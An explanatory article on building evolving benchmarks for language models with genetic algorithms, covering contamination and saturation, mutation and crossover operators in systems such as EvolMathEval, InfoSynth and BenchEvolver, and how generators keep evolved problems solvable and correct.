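# Evolving AI benchmarks with genetic algorithms: novelty, solvability, difficulty and limits

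## Why fixed benchmarks lose value and how a genetic algorithm works

A benchmark for language models is a set of problems with reference solutions, which are the answers or programs counted as correct. Researchers give the problems to models and compare their pass rates, the share of attempts each model gets right. Most benchmarks are fixed. A team writes and checks the problems once, publishes them, and everyone uses the same set for years. This keeps scores comparable, but the problems leak into training data, and eventually the best models all score near the top.

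An evolving benchmark replaces a fixed set of problems with a generator. The generator starts with seed problems from an existing benchmark or a program. Over several rounds, it changes and combines them and keeps the results that are valid, new and hard. This procedure is a genetic algorithm or a simplified version of one. Researchers have built such generators mainly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers.

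### Contamination, memorisation and saturation

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies, in a model's training data. Outsiders can seldom establish it, because developers rarely publish their training data and a search for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations. Even when a leak is confirmed, its effect on the score is still unknown. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured that effect with 2,048 small programming tasks. Each task has four candidate values, only one of which makes the program work, and nothing in the task reveals which. Singh separately trained two versions of the same model, each on the answers to one half of the tasks. The models scored about 25% on tasks whose answers they had not seen, as expected from guessing. On the others they scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher, depending on the model and the programming language. Because the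 effect varied this much, and the experiment covered only two models and one training recipe, it gives no correction factor to subtract from published scores.

Memorisation occurs when a model reproduces a particular answer because it learned that answer in training. *LogitTrace* (2025) formally defines a text as memorised if there is some prompt after which the model gives it a high average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one) and a log-probability that exceeds every alternative's by a set margin. The definition is useful but loose, since a model that can add will also give "4" a much higher probability than any alternative after "2 + 2 =". To separate recall from competence, researchers need an experiment in which they control what the model saw. In one such experiment, *Hubble* (2025), a single copy of a test question in the training data was enough to raise accuracy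 on some benchmarks, with no reliable gain on unseen questions from the same benchmarks.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum, so their scores no longer distinguish them. LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming problems, is a current example. According to *BenchEvolver* (2026), frontier models solve over 99% of its easy problems on a single attempt, and over 90% on average across all difficulty levels.

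Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned saturation into an index. They take the gap between the best score and the fifth-best and divide it by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the amount that chance in a finite test would produce:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = \exp(-R^2)$$

$S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise and close to 0 when it is large. On a test of 400 problems with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 92%, $S$ is 0.86. Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 have an $S$ of 0.7 or more, which counts as high or very high saturation.

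That count depends on one technical choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of $n$ problems as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. With all 400 problems counted, the index in the example drops to 0.05. When they tried the full size, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but "nearly half" is less certain. The index also runs high when the top models cluster at a low score, a pattern they call stagnation.

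These troubles can occur separately. A model may have trained on a problem without memorising it, and a benchmark that never leaked will still saturate once models master its subject, in which case saturation reflects real progress. In the sample of Akhtar and colleagues, the four private benchmarks were about as saturated as the 56 public ones. Four is too small a number to be conclusive, but the result is what we would expect if keeping a benchmark private stops models from copying its answers but doesn't stop it from saturating as models improve.

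Contamination and saturation also need different remedies. New problems of the same difficulty address contamination but not saturation. Harder problems restore the differences between models for a while. Rewording existing problems may do neither. In Singh's experiment, paraphrasing the task left the advantage from contamination almost intact. However, the hidden answer stayed the same in that experiment, and a generator that changes both the answer and the wording removes that advantage.

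### The algorithm, and the loop for benchmark problems

A genetic algorithm searches for good solutions by keeping many candidates at once and breeding new ones from the better ones. Recent work such as *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) still cites John Holland's *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* and David Goldberg's 1989 textbook for the method.

Suppose a hiker must choose among 100 items, each with a weight and a value, without exceeding a weight limit. Each possible packing can be written as a string of 100 digits, with 1 for "take" and 0 for "leave", and there are far too many strings to try them all. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of perhaps 50 random packings. A fitness function scores each packing by its total value, or gives it zero if it is too heavy. Selection then picks parents, favoring higher scores. Under the common "roulette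 wheel" rule, a packing that scores 30 is three times as likely to be picked as one that scores 10. Crossover combines two parents, for example by joining the first 50 digits of one to the last 50 of the other, which can bring together two good halves. Mutation flips a digit or two in a copy of one parent, which can add an item that none of the parents carried. The new packings compete with the old ones for the 50 places in the next generation. Selection steers the search toward higher scores, but the algorithm may never find the best packing.

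For a benchmark, the candidates are problems. The evolver is the program or language model that carries out the mutations and crossovers. The fitness function usually rewards difficulty, often judged by whether a few chosen target models fail. One mutation in *InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns the task of summing a list of numbers into that of summing a list that may contain other lists, nested to any depth. A crossover in the same paper combines a task about rotating a list by a given number of steps with one about sums of neighbouring elements. The child problem is to write a function that performs the rotation while keeping the sum of any three neighbours under a limit.

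That last problem has a hole in it. Once the caller fixes the number of steps, only one rotation is possible, and the statement leaves open what the function should return if that rotation breaks the limit. Garg and colleagues have a later step in which a model fills in missing details of this sort, but the example shows how problems differ from packings. Every string of 100 digits is a packing, if perhaps a bad one, whereas a changed or combined problem may not be a problem at all. The loop therefore needs a step that the hiker's version lacks:

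```
population ← seed problems, each with its fitness
repeat for each generation:
    parents   ← pick from population, favouring high fitness
    offspring ← mutate single parents; cross pairs of parents
    offspring ← drop every problem that is invalid or a near-copy
    fitness   ← test the remaining offspring on the target models
    population ← keep the fittest of population and offspring
return population
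```

The validity check has to come before selection, because a broken problem looks like a very hard one. If the reference solution is wrong, the benchmark marks every correct answer as a failure, and the pass rate falls towards zero. Suppose 10 of 100 offspring are broken in this way, no model solves them, and the other 90 have pass rates of 30% or more. A generator that keeps the 20 hardest without checking keeps all 10 broken ones, so the share of broken problems rises from 10% to 50% in one generation, and those problems become parents. The pseudocode in *BenchEvolver* follows the same order as the loop above, and runs the target models only on candidates that pass the consistency checks, either at first or after limited repairs.

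Software engineers evolved test inputs this way before anyone evolved questions for language models. In evolutionary testing, each candidate is an input to a program, and the fitness function measures how close the input comes to causing trouble. To look for a program's worst-case running time, for example, a tester times the program on each input, breeds new inputs from the slowest ones and repeats. *EvolMathEval* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly applies this idea to mathematics, using problems as the test cases and their difficulty as the fitness. Researchers have also evolved hard instances for optimisation solvers since about 2003, according to *Generating Instances with Performance Differences* (2021), and *Evolving combinatorial problem instances that are difficult to solve* (van Hemert, 2006) used such instances to stress-test the algorithms. A software tester can detect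 a crash or a slow run without knowing the correct output, but a model's answer to a mathematics problem can be counted as a failure only if the correct answer is already known.

### New, valid and hard enough

Each evolved problem must be new, valid and suitably hard. It is new if a model cannot solve it by recalling the solution to a published problem. It is valid if the statement determines the answer, and the reference solution and tests agree with it. It is suitably hard if the target models sometimes fail but at least one of them sometimes succeeds, since a problem that every model solves, or that none ever does, does not help to distinguish between them.

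Each of these requirements is easy to meet alone. Changing only the numbers in a seed problem produces a valid problem that is barely new, while randomly changing its wording and conditions produces a new one that is probably invalid. Meeting the requirements together is harder because of how people and programs confirm answers. They look up a published solution, which a new problem does not have, or they ask several capable models and trust the answer on which the models agree, which works worst on problems that capable models get wrong. The answers to the newest and hardest problems are therefore the hardest to check. The conflict is mild where validity requires less. *Automatic Generation of Multi-Objective Optimization Benchmark Problems via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026) describes a generator that writes mathematical functions for testing optimisation programs. The generator only has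 to confirm that a function yields proper numbers, which it does on 10,000 random inputs, whereas the validity of a competition problem has no equally easy test.

InfoSynth offers some evidence that the conflict is real. Garg and colleagues found that filtering and clean-up made the problem sets less novel, and they suggest that the evolver has more trouble solving problems unlike those it trained on. Survival rates also offer some support. When the evolver wrote easier, equal and harder variants of easy Python seeds, 539 of 1,002 generated problems remained after filtering, compared with 219 of 1,007 when it wrote only harder ones. (The paper labels these figures as problems removed, but they match its pass rates only if they are the problems left.) However, when the pipeline also favoured candidates unlike the existing ones, 468 of 994 problems survived in the harder-only condition. The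 survival rates reflect the removal of near-duplicates as well as faulty problems.

In *BenchEvolver*, most evolvers did worse on harder seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced at least one accepted problem from 14 of 22 easy seeds but only 7 of 20 hard ones, while Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well on both, with 18 of 22 and 16 of 20. Some seeds may have failed because the new problems were valid but no harder than the originals, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean that more problems were invalid.

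### Five systems, and how far each is a genetic algorithm

Systems that evolve benchmarks differ in how much of the genetic algorithm they use. Two other systems from 2026 can be compared with EvolMathEval, InfoSynth and BenchEvolver. *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) describes GeneBench, which rewrites the programs in existing coding benchmarks so that they behave the same but look more like real-world software. *MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evolves the program that generates the benchmark, called a harness.

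| System | What it evolves | Crossover | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvolMathEval, Wang and colleagues | Mathematics word problems: first the equations, then the text | Yes: the second problem needs the first one's answer | Yes, for two generations |
| InfoSynth, Garg and colleagues | Python problems with solutions and tests | Yes: a prompt asks for a combination of existing problems | Yes, in separate colonies |
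| GeneBench, Chen and colleagues | Programs inside existing coding tasks | No: 22 operators, each acting on one parent | Yes: many variants of one program |
| BenchEvolver, *BenchEvolver* | Reference solutions, from which it derives statements and tests | No | No: one line of descent per seed |
| MetaBench-Harness, Chen and colleagues | The program that generates the benchmark | No | No: several candidates a round, of which one survives |

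Only EvolMathEval and InfoSynth have all the parts of the textbook algorithm, and both modify it. EvolMathEval sends its easiest problems back for a second round of changes, whereas the textbook algorithm would breed from the best ones. InfoSynth selects problems for dissimilarity rather than for measured model failure. It also lets problems that fail its checks serve as parents, but keeps them out of the finished benchmark.

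BenchEvolver is closer to hill climbing. It mutates the latest accepted descendant of a seed and accepts the child only if it is valid, at least as hard as its parent and harder than the original seed. Each seed has a single line of descent, so there are no other variants to fall back on when the line gets stuck. A shared record of the mutations tried on all seeds partly compensates by steering each line away from ideas that others have already used. *Benchmark Self-Evolving* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "evolving" even more loosely, for six operations that reframe existing test items.

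When a language model generates the new problems, crossover can differ little from mutation. In *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models* (2026), the only difference is that the crossover prompt contains two example problems and the mutation prompt contains one. The model determines what to take from each parent problem.

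## How problems are mutated and recombined

A benchmark problem exists in several forms. A word problem has a text and an underlying set of equations. A programming task has a statement, a reference solution and tests, and sometimes a program for the model to translate, repair or trace. A mutation changes one of these forms, and the generator must then update the others to match. The form chosen determines which changes are possible. A program that changes an equation can recompute the answer, but it can make only the kinds of change its programmer specified. A language model can change the text in almost any way, but the answer is then unknown until someone solves the new problem.

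### Changing the equations

EvolMathEval builds its own seed problems as systems of linear equations. A program picks whole numbers between 1 and 20 as the solution, five of them in the standard setting, and writes five equations around them. One system in the paper concerns cups ($c$), milk bottles ($m$), pencils ($p$), pens ($n$) and hats ($h$):

$$4c+3m=101,\quad 0.5p=2.5,\quad 3p+3n=66$$
$$-2c+4p=-20,\quad -4p-m-0.5h=-32.5$$

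The question asks for the number of hats. There are 5 pencils, which gives 20 cups, then 7 milk bottles, and finally 11 hats.

Wang and colleagues apply six mutation operators to such a system, three to the formulas and then three to the wording. Between these two stages, templates turn the formulas into sentences and a language model smooths them. The examples below paraphrase the paper's additions to the hats problem.

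| Operator | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate replacement (formula) | A vague link between the unknown and a quantity that is easy to find | The hats might outnumber twice the pencils minus 7.5 |
| Useless mathematical condition (formula) | Exact equations about unrelated quantities | Five times the biscuits, minus three times the apples, plus the notebooks, makes 12 |
| Misleading mathematical condition (formula) | A vague relation among the problem's own quantities | Cups minus pencils is roughly milk bottles plus 2 |
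| Misleading textual condition (wording) | An unclear reference or a false causal link | After a review of the notebooks, the biscuits seem to affect the supply of drinks |
| Background information (wording) | A setting | Students are collecting items for a charity event |
| Irrelevant topic condition (wording) | A fragment of an unrelated story | Rebels decode an alien artefact whose signal shifts by 12 hertz a second |

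All six operators add material without changing the five original equations, so the answer conveniently remains 11. After any number of mutations, the solver still faces the same small linear system, and the added difficulty lies in identifying the relevant sentences.

Some of that difficulty is fair, because the biscuit equations share no quantity with the question and a careful solver can set them aside. The vague relations are less clearly fair. Cups minus pencils is 15 and milk bottles plus 2 is 9, so the statement that they are roughly equal is false on any ordinary reading, and a solver who takes it seriously runs into a contradiction. Wang and colleagues examined wrong answers to problems with an approximate replacement and found that in 77% to 100% of them, depending on the model, the model had followed a flawed shortcut instead of the exact equations. This is a weakness in the models,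 since the exact equations are enough to solve the problem. But the operator also tests whether a model will disregard a sentence that the problem presents as given, which is a different skill from algebra.

A program that holds the equations could also add an unknown, make an equation quadratic or ask for a different quantity, recomputing the answer each time. EvolMathEval gets its variety from new random seeds instead. To evolve a published collection such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it first uses a language model to extract the equations from the text.

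### Changing program code

Some coding benchmarks give the model a program and ask what it outputs, where its bug is or how to write it in Java. For these benchmarks, a mutation can rewrite the program in any way that preserves its behavior, because the old tests and answers then still apply.

*Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (Guan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses five simple operators of this kind. Two rename the variables, either to `var1`, `var2` and so on or to random letters. A third converts `for` loops to `while` loops and vice versa, a fourth replaces a constant such as 5 with `7 - 2`, and a fifth adds a condition that is always true, so that `if i == 3` becomes `if i == 3 and ((8 > 6) or (8 < 6))`. Even renaming can change a model's answer. GPT-4o mini correctly predicted that one function would return a list beginning with 395, but when the parameter `lists` was renamed `var1`,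 it predicted the single number 395.

GeneBench makes heavier changes, which require the program as a syntax tree. A parser produces the tree by splitting the program into its parts, with a function at the top, its statements below it, and the pieces of each statement below that. The statement `total = a + b` becomes an assignment with two branches, one for the name `total` and one for an addition, which branches again into `a` and `b`. These nodes are the genes in GeneBench's genetic algorithm. An operator finds the nodes it can handle, picks one at random from those it has not yet rewritten, and rewrites it. It also analyses the order of the statements and which functions call which, so that it can move code without separating a variable from its value.

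To decide what to add, Chen and colleagues spent a month reading 2,692 files from widely used Python projects. They wrote 22 operators, of which 12 restructure the code, eight add calls to outside libraries and two rename things. The restructuring operators include these:

- *CreateFunction* moves existing statements into a function of their own, and *CreateModuleDependencies* moves functions into another file.
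- *TransformLoopToRecursion* replaces a loop by a function that calls itself.
- *AddThread* hands part of the work to a separate thread, which can run alongside the main program, and collects the result from a queue.
- *IntroduceDecorator* wraps a function inside another function.
- *TransformPrimToCompound* stores a single value in a list or a similar container.

The paper's main example starts with a function of a few lines that trims text and capitalises its last letter. The evolved version does the capitalising in another file, inside a thread, and wraps the whole function in a decorator. It also runs a statistical test on six fixed numbers and shuffles a three-item list, but uses neither result. By the paper's own measure, it is 20 times as complex as the original.

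The operators imitate the appearance of real software better than its logic. Most of the code they add does nothing. The decorator returns whatever the function returned, and the program starts the thread and immediately waits for it to finish, so nothing runs in parallel. Threads and decorators are also common in real projects, as Chen and colleagues show with an excerpt from an astronomy library, but there they serve a purpose, which helps readers understand them.

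Applying a single GeneBench operator hardly affected the models that Chen and colleagues tested. Programs in the finished benchmark have had 10.7 operators applied on average, and those that turned a model's success into a failure have had 12.8. By contrast, Guan and colleagues saw many models' scores fall by more than 10% when they replaced only constants. The difference may be because their operators change every suitable place in a program, such as all the loops or all the names, whereas one step in GeneBench changes one place.

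Operators that preserve a program's behaviour also preserve the published answers to questions about its output. A model that recognises the original function despite the added code can therefore still use an answer it has memorised.

### Changing the text

InfoSynth has a language model rewrite the statement of a programming task. Garg and colleagues ask for three children of each parent: one a bit easier, one equally difficult and one a bit harder. The easier and equally difficult versions must be conceptually similar to the parent without paraphrasing it, but the instruction for the harder version has no such condition.

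One parent problem is to find the perimeter of a rectangle. The easier child is to find the area of a rectangle, and the child of equal difficulty is to find the area of a trapezoid. The harder child is to find the area of a rhombus from its diagonals and then use the side lengths to check whether the rhombus is a square. No operator on equations or syntax trees would have moved from rectangles to rhombuses. But the evolver also made the harder task slightly odd, because every rhombus has four equal sides, so comparing them can't show whether it is a square. A sensible solution would compare the diagonals.

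Another family starts from a task about filtering students by height and width. Its harder child asks for the students' passwords, filtered by height, width, weight and four rules about which characters a password must contain. Garg and colleagues say that the harder versions in this family need only more code or bookkeeping. That is the easiest way to follow an instruction to make a task harder, and the prompt doesn't rule it out.

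Asking for harder problems produces harder ones on average, but the size of the effect depends on the model solving them. With seeds from MBPP, a collection of basic Python tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 70.05% of the seeds, 70.13% of the problems from mixed easier, equal and harder mutations, and 62.56% of those from harder-only mutation. The mixed setting therefore added no difficulty for o4-mini, but the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 60.43% on the seeds to 45.83% on the mixed problems and 30.14% on the harder-only ones. Garg and colleagues include the easier and equal versions for variety, because problems from harder-only mutation cluster around fewer topics.

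A generator can also limit a language model to a list of permitted rewrites. Wang and colleagues' *Benchmark Self-Evolving* uses several cooperating models to reframe existing test items in six fixed ways, some of which target shortcuts and others one sub-skill at a time. Such a list makes it easier to tell what each child item tests, but it excludes any rewrite its designers did not think of.

### Changing the reference solution

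Rewriting a problem's statement gives the generator a new task but no solution to it. BenchEvolver therefore starts with the solution. The evolver rewrites the parent's reference program into one that does something harder. A second prompt turns the new program into a statement, and a third produces code that generates test inputs. Running the new program on those inputs gives the expected outputs.

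The evolver must make one main algorithmic change that leaves the parent's method insufficient, and must explain why that method fails. *BenchEvolver* lists several forms the change can take: a method whose running time grows more slowly with input size, a richer data structure, a new mathematical formulation, or input limits under which the parent's shortcut fails.

One seed task gives a list of numbers and a lower and upper limit for each position. The solver must count the lists that have the same differences between neighbours and stay within the limits. Any such list is the original with the same constant added to every number. Each pair of limits allows a range of constants, and the answer is the number of constants that fall in every range. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with limits 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, the constant can be 0 or 1, so the answer is 2.

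The evolved task replaces the differences with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. The solver now looks for the first number of the new list, $x$, which determines the rest. But the values of $x$ that satisfy one pair of limits may have gaps between them. For example, $x$ XOR 2 lies between 1 and 2 when $x$ is 0 or 3, but not when it is 1 or 2. The solver can therefore no longer intersect ranges and has to construct $x$ one binary digit at a time. On the input above, the answer falls from 2 to 1. A small edit to the program changed both the answer and the method, which neither EvolMathEval's additions nor GeneBench's rewrites can do.

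Successive mutations can build on each other by applying the same question to increasingly complicated structures. Another seed asks for the person who holds the largest value that occurs only once in a list, which takes a single count. Its first descendant asks this about up to 500,000 stretches of a list of up to 500,000 numbers. Recounting for every stretch could take 250 billion steps, so the solver must reuse earlier work. The next descendant replaces the stretches with paths through a tree.

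Under its instructions, the statement writer must follow the code when it disagrees with the evolver's notes, and must state any rule the code uses to break ties. This keeps the statement consistent with the solution, but a mistake in the program can end up in the statement as if it were a rule.

*BenchEvolver* compares its method with a generator that writes the problem statement first, using GPT-5.4-mini as the evolver for both. The statement-first generator produced at least one accepted problem from 29 of 65 seeds, and another model judged 79.3% of its accepted problems valid. BenchEvolver produced at least one from 45 seeds, with 97.7% judged valid. Part of that gap may be due to BenchEvolver's memory of earlier attempts. A version that mutated solutions without the memory succeeded on 37 seeds, with 86.2% judged valid. The method also requires a solution that a computer can run, so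 it suits programming and numerical science but has no obvious counterpart for mathematical proofs.

### Crossover: chaining and merging

EvolMathEval's crossover leaves both parents almost whole and makes one depend on the other. Suppose the answer to problem A is 15 and the first number in problem B is 30. The operator divides 30 by 15 and gets 2. It then replaces the 30 in B with the letter X, and adds an instruction to multiply the answer to A by 2 and use the result as X. The model has to solve A, work out that X is 30 and solve B. In general, with $k_B$ for the number removed from B:

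$$R = \frac{k_B}{\text{answer to A}}, \qquad X = R \times \text{answer to A} = k_B$$

X always equals the number it replaced, so B keeps its old answer and the generator needs no new solution. Each pair yields two children, one with A first and one with B first. The ratio can be negative or fractional. In the hats problem, whose answer is 11, the operator includes an instruction to multiply the answer by −3/11, which makes X equal to −3.

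B's answer would not depend on X if a solver could find it without the equation that contains X. When EvolMathEval builds the seeds, it therefore checks whether the quantities required by the final step could be determined without the first equation, which will contain X. If they could, it rejects the seed. The hats problem passes because, without its first equation, nothing determines the number of milk bottles.

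In InfoSynth, Garg and colleagues show the language model four or five tasks and ask for a new one that combines core concepts from at least two. In one example, one parent task is a game in which Alice and Bob take turns capturing pawns with a knight, and the other asks for the largest rectangle with its corners on given points. In the child task, Alice and Bob take turns removing points from a plane, and the winner is the player who leaves no four points that form a rectangle. A solver who knows how to solve both parent tasks still has to work out the new game.

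The main difference between the two methods is that a chain consists of two exercises a solver can do in order, while a merged problem can contain requirements that interact, so that neither parent's solution is much help. The drawback of merging is that the child has no inherited answer and sometimes no complete statement. When InfoSynth combined a task about fourth powers of odd numbers with one about the XOR of pairs, the child required a "combined metric" of two sums but did not specify whether the function should return both sums or their total.

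Merging also becomes less reliable when repeated. Garg and colleagues found that children of earlier crossovers failed their checks disproportionately often. The evolver tended to satisfy the interacting requirements one after another rather than jointly, and it often wrote a correct solution but tests that expected the wrong outputs. Chains can grow without that problem because every link keeps its answer, but their text gets longer. Wang and colleagues stop after two generations partly because the problems become long and hard to read.

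### How much difficulty chaining adds

Wang and colleagues tested 12 models on problems made with all the kinds of operator, and then on problems made with one kind left out at a time, to find out what each kind contributes. The models' average accuracy on the final answer was 38% with all the operators, 43% without the wording operators, 54% without the formula operators and 59% without crossover.

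Crossover has the largest effect on average, as Wang and colleagues say, but not for every model. For five of the 12 models, including all three Qwen3 models, removing the formula operators raised accuracy more than removing crossover did. The wording operators, which add details such as alien artefacts and charity events, have the smallest effect.

DeepSeek-V3 had the most striking drop, from 74.07% without crossover to 26.81% with it. Some of this drop is expected because the model must solve both parts of a combined problem. If its successes on the two parts are independent, a model that solves 74.07% of single problems should solve both parts about 55% of the time (0.7407²). That accounts for 19 of the 47 percentage points lost and leaves 28 unexplained.

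DeepSeek-V3 solved 74.07% of problems that stood alone, but when a second problem was attached, it solved the first only 36.10% of the time. It reached the correct final answer in 26.81% of chains. If it never did so without solving the first problem, it completed 74% of the chains it had started correctly, which is its usual rate for a single problem. On that assumption, the second problem was no harder than an ordinary one, and the whole unexplained loss occurred at the first. When Wang and colleagues read the failures, they found that models had often ignored the first problem.

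The table makes the same calculation for six of the models, using the scores that Wang and colleagues report. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Single problem | Both parts, if independent | Final answer, observed | First part, observed | Second part, given the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.1 | 54.9 | 26.8 | 36.1 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.6 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 94.9 | 91.9 |
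| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 90.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 | 82.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-o3 | 92.0 | 84.6 | 68.2 | 88.6 | 76.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.4 | 51.0 | 57.5 | 80.0 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.0 | 38.4 | 20.0 | 36.0 | 55.6 |

Like DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B had accuracy on the first part that fell sharply when a second part followed. DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to the prediction and Kimi-K2 did better than predicted, while o3 lost most of its points on the second part. Round scores such as 82.00% and 74.00% suggest that some models answered only about 50 problems, and with so few, a gap of six points could easily be due to chance. The fall in DeepSeek-V3's first-part score is far too large to be explained by chance.

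Crossover lowered accuracy by 21 points across all 12 models. A fall of about 15 points would be expected if errors on the chained problems were independent, so most of the fall comes from compounding errors. Compounding adds little difficulty to a saturated benchmark, where models make few errors on single problems. A model that solves 99% of single problems would solve 98% of independent pairs, and it would take a chain of 69 problems to bring it below 50%.

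The rest of the effect is larger for some models but harder to interpret. Skipping the first of two questions is a failure, but hardly one of mathematical reasoning, and a clearer prompt or a little training might fix it. Wang and colleagues attribute the skipping to the pressure of a dependent follow-up task. Their experiment has no condition in which two independent problems share a prompt, so it cannot separate that pressure from the mere presence of a second question.

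### Language models as operators

InfoSynth and BenchEvolver both use a language model to make the change. *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models* uses the simplest version of this idea to generate formulas for testing optimisation programs. The parents serve only as examples in the prompt, one for a mutation and two for a crossover, and the method relies on the model's tendency to continue the pattern in the examples. For instance, given a formula in five variables, the model altered some variables and added the term $x_0/(1+x_4^2)$.

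*Automatic Generation of Multi-Objective Optimization Benchmark Problems* (2026) adds explicit instructions to "slightly mutate" one parent or "combine" two. Neither instruction specifies which features to keep or change, which leaves that choice to the model.

A language model can make a wider range of changes than fixed operators can. Chen and colleagues needed a month of reading and a good deal of program analysis to produce 22 operators, whereas an operator for a language model can be written in one sentence. The model can replace subtraction with XOR, or a list with a tree, without anyone specifying those changes in advance, and it can work on text that has no formal representation. It can also use information that a fixed operator would ignore. For example, BenchEvolver's prompt includes the target models' reasoning errors so that the evolver can aim at those errors.

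A genetic algorithm breeds from good candidates because their children tend to resemble them. If a child has little in common with its parent, the parent's score is a poor guide to the child's, and the search comes close to writing problems from scratch. One of BenchEvolver's scientific seed problems is to compute a measure of entanglement for a whole system of qubits, the units of a quantum computer. The child problem, which shares only the subject, is to find the pair of qubits that would do best in a test of non-classical correlation. Another child in the same paper keeps its parent as a component. The parent task is to simulate a pendulum, and the child task is to estimate a system's unknown starting state and parameters from a few observations, which requires the solver to run the simulation repeatedly.

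Crossover has the same weakness. In textbook crossover, every digit of the child comes from one of its parents. Garg and colleagues similarly say that their crossover draws on existing concepts, while mutation supplies new ones. But the child problem about fourth powers and XOR takes some of its pairs from "the first k even numbers" and the last k elements of the list, and neither parent contains those restrictions.

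An open-ended operator is also harder to study. Wang and colleagues could remove the formula operators and measure the difference, but an instruction to increase the difficulty has no parts to remove. If the children turn out harder, someone has to read them to learn whether the cause is a deeper idea, more bookkeeping or an unclear statement. BenchEvolver's requirement that the parent's method fail on the child is meant to exclude the last two, but the model may not follow that instruction.

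Most generators therefore use the language model for only part of the work. In GeneBench, a program transforms the code, and the model only replaces artificial names with natural ones. In EvolMathEval, a program fixes the equations and the answer before the model writes any text, although the model's wording can still misstate an equation. In InfoSynth and BenchEvolver, the model determines the content of the new problem, so they depend much more on later checks.

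## Keeping every new problem solvable and its answer correct

Changing or combining problems can produce a problem with no answer, several answers, or an answer that differs from the reference solution. Generators guard against this in four ways. The strongest is to choose the answer first and build a problem that provably has it. The next strongest is to rewrite a program without changing its behaviour and confirm this with its existing tests, which cover only some inputs. Generators that change the answer often rely on agreement between independent solvers, although these may share a mistake. The weakest is having a language model judge whether the problem is sound.

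### Choosing the answer first

Wang and colleagues build EvolMathEval's seed problems backwards from the answer. For a problem with $n$ unknowns, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a random whole number for each unknown.
2. Write the left-hand sides of $n$ equations, each containing only a few unknowns. The unknown that the question asks for appears only in the last equation, together with at least one other.
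3. Test whether the first $n-1$ equations determine the other $n-1$ unknowns.
4. Test whether a solver needs the first equation.
5. If both tests succeed, insert the chosen numbers into the left-hand sides to calculate the right-hand sides. Otherwise, start again.

Both tests use the rank of a table of coefficients. The rank is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, every row that is a combination of the others.

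Choosing the numbers first ensures that the equations have a solution, but they may have more than one. For example, $x+y=7$ and $2x+2y=14$ hold for both $x=2$, $y=5$ and $x=3$, $y=4$. The first test rejects these equations because their coefficient matrix has rank 1, and two unknowns require rank 2. When a system passes the test, the first $n-1$ equations fix every unknown except the target, and the last equation then determines the target.

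Suppose the algorithm picks $x=2$, $y=5$ and $z=4$, and asks for $z$ in this system:

$$x+y=7,\qquad 2x-y=-1,\qquad x+y+z=11$$

The first test looks at the coefficients of $x$ and $y$ in the first two equations. The second test leaves out the first equation and looks at the coefficients of the same two unknowns, which are the ones that accompany $z$ in the last equation. Only $2x-y=-1$ remains for this test:

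$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}=2,\qquad \operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\end{pmatrix}=1<2$$

The system passes both tests, and its answer is unique. But a solver can subtract the first equation from the third and get $z=4$ without using the second equation or finding $x$ or $y$. So although the construction guarantees exactly one answer, a problem can take less work to solve than its number of equations suggests.

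In their appendix, Wang and colleagues say the second test confirms that no equation is redundant, but their procedure checks only the first equation. Their hats problem contains a redundant equation, the one about pencils and pens. No other equation mentions pens, so a solver can find the number of hats without it.

The test can also accept a system whose first equation isn't needed. Swapping the first two equations in the example makes the test leave out $2x-y=-1$ and check $x+y=7$. The rank is again 1, so the system passes, even though $z$ follows from the other two equations. If crossover used this system as the second problem in a chain, a solver could skip the first problem. The error occurs because the test checks whether the remaining equations determine $x$ and $y$ separately, but the solver needs only their sum. It cannot occur if the last equation contains just one unknown besides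 the target, as in the standard setting of two unknowns per equation. However, the last equation of the hats problem contains three unknowns.

### What later additions do to the guarantee

The proof covers the equations, but EvolMathEval's mutations then add sentences around them. Many of these sentences don't change the answer. For example, the hats problem gains three equations about biscuits, apples and notebooks. They have no solution in whole numbers, which is unrealistic for a school charity event, but the number of hats is still 11. A remark that one quantity is "related to" another doesn't rule out any values.

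The risk comes from added sentences that state a precise relation among the problem's own quantities. Wang and colleagues prompt a language model to write misleading sentences without stating an algebraic relationship between the relevant items. Yet one of the sentences in the hats problem begins with the condition that the milk bottles and hats together equal the cups in number. This is false, because there are 7 milk bottles, 11 hats and 20 cups. A solver who relies on it gets 13 hats, and one who combines it with all five original equations finds no solution. The sentence starts with "if", so a careful reader has some grounds for ignoring it, but the problem is well posed only if everyone accepts an unwritten rule that the plain equations take precedence over the other sentences.

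Wang and colleagues automatically extracted the formulas from the final texts of 300 evolved problems and found that 298 (99.3%) contained all the original ones. This is good evidence that the language model seldom lost or altered an equation when it polished the wording. The check does not show that 99.3% of the problems are valid, because a text that contains the original equations and a contradictory one would also pass. Wang and colleagues also read a 30% sample, but they were checking readability and coherence.

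The generator could run a further check with little extra computation. It has the value of every quantity in the original equations, so it could substitute these values into each precise condition it adds and reject any condition that is false.

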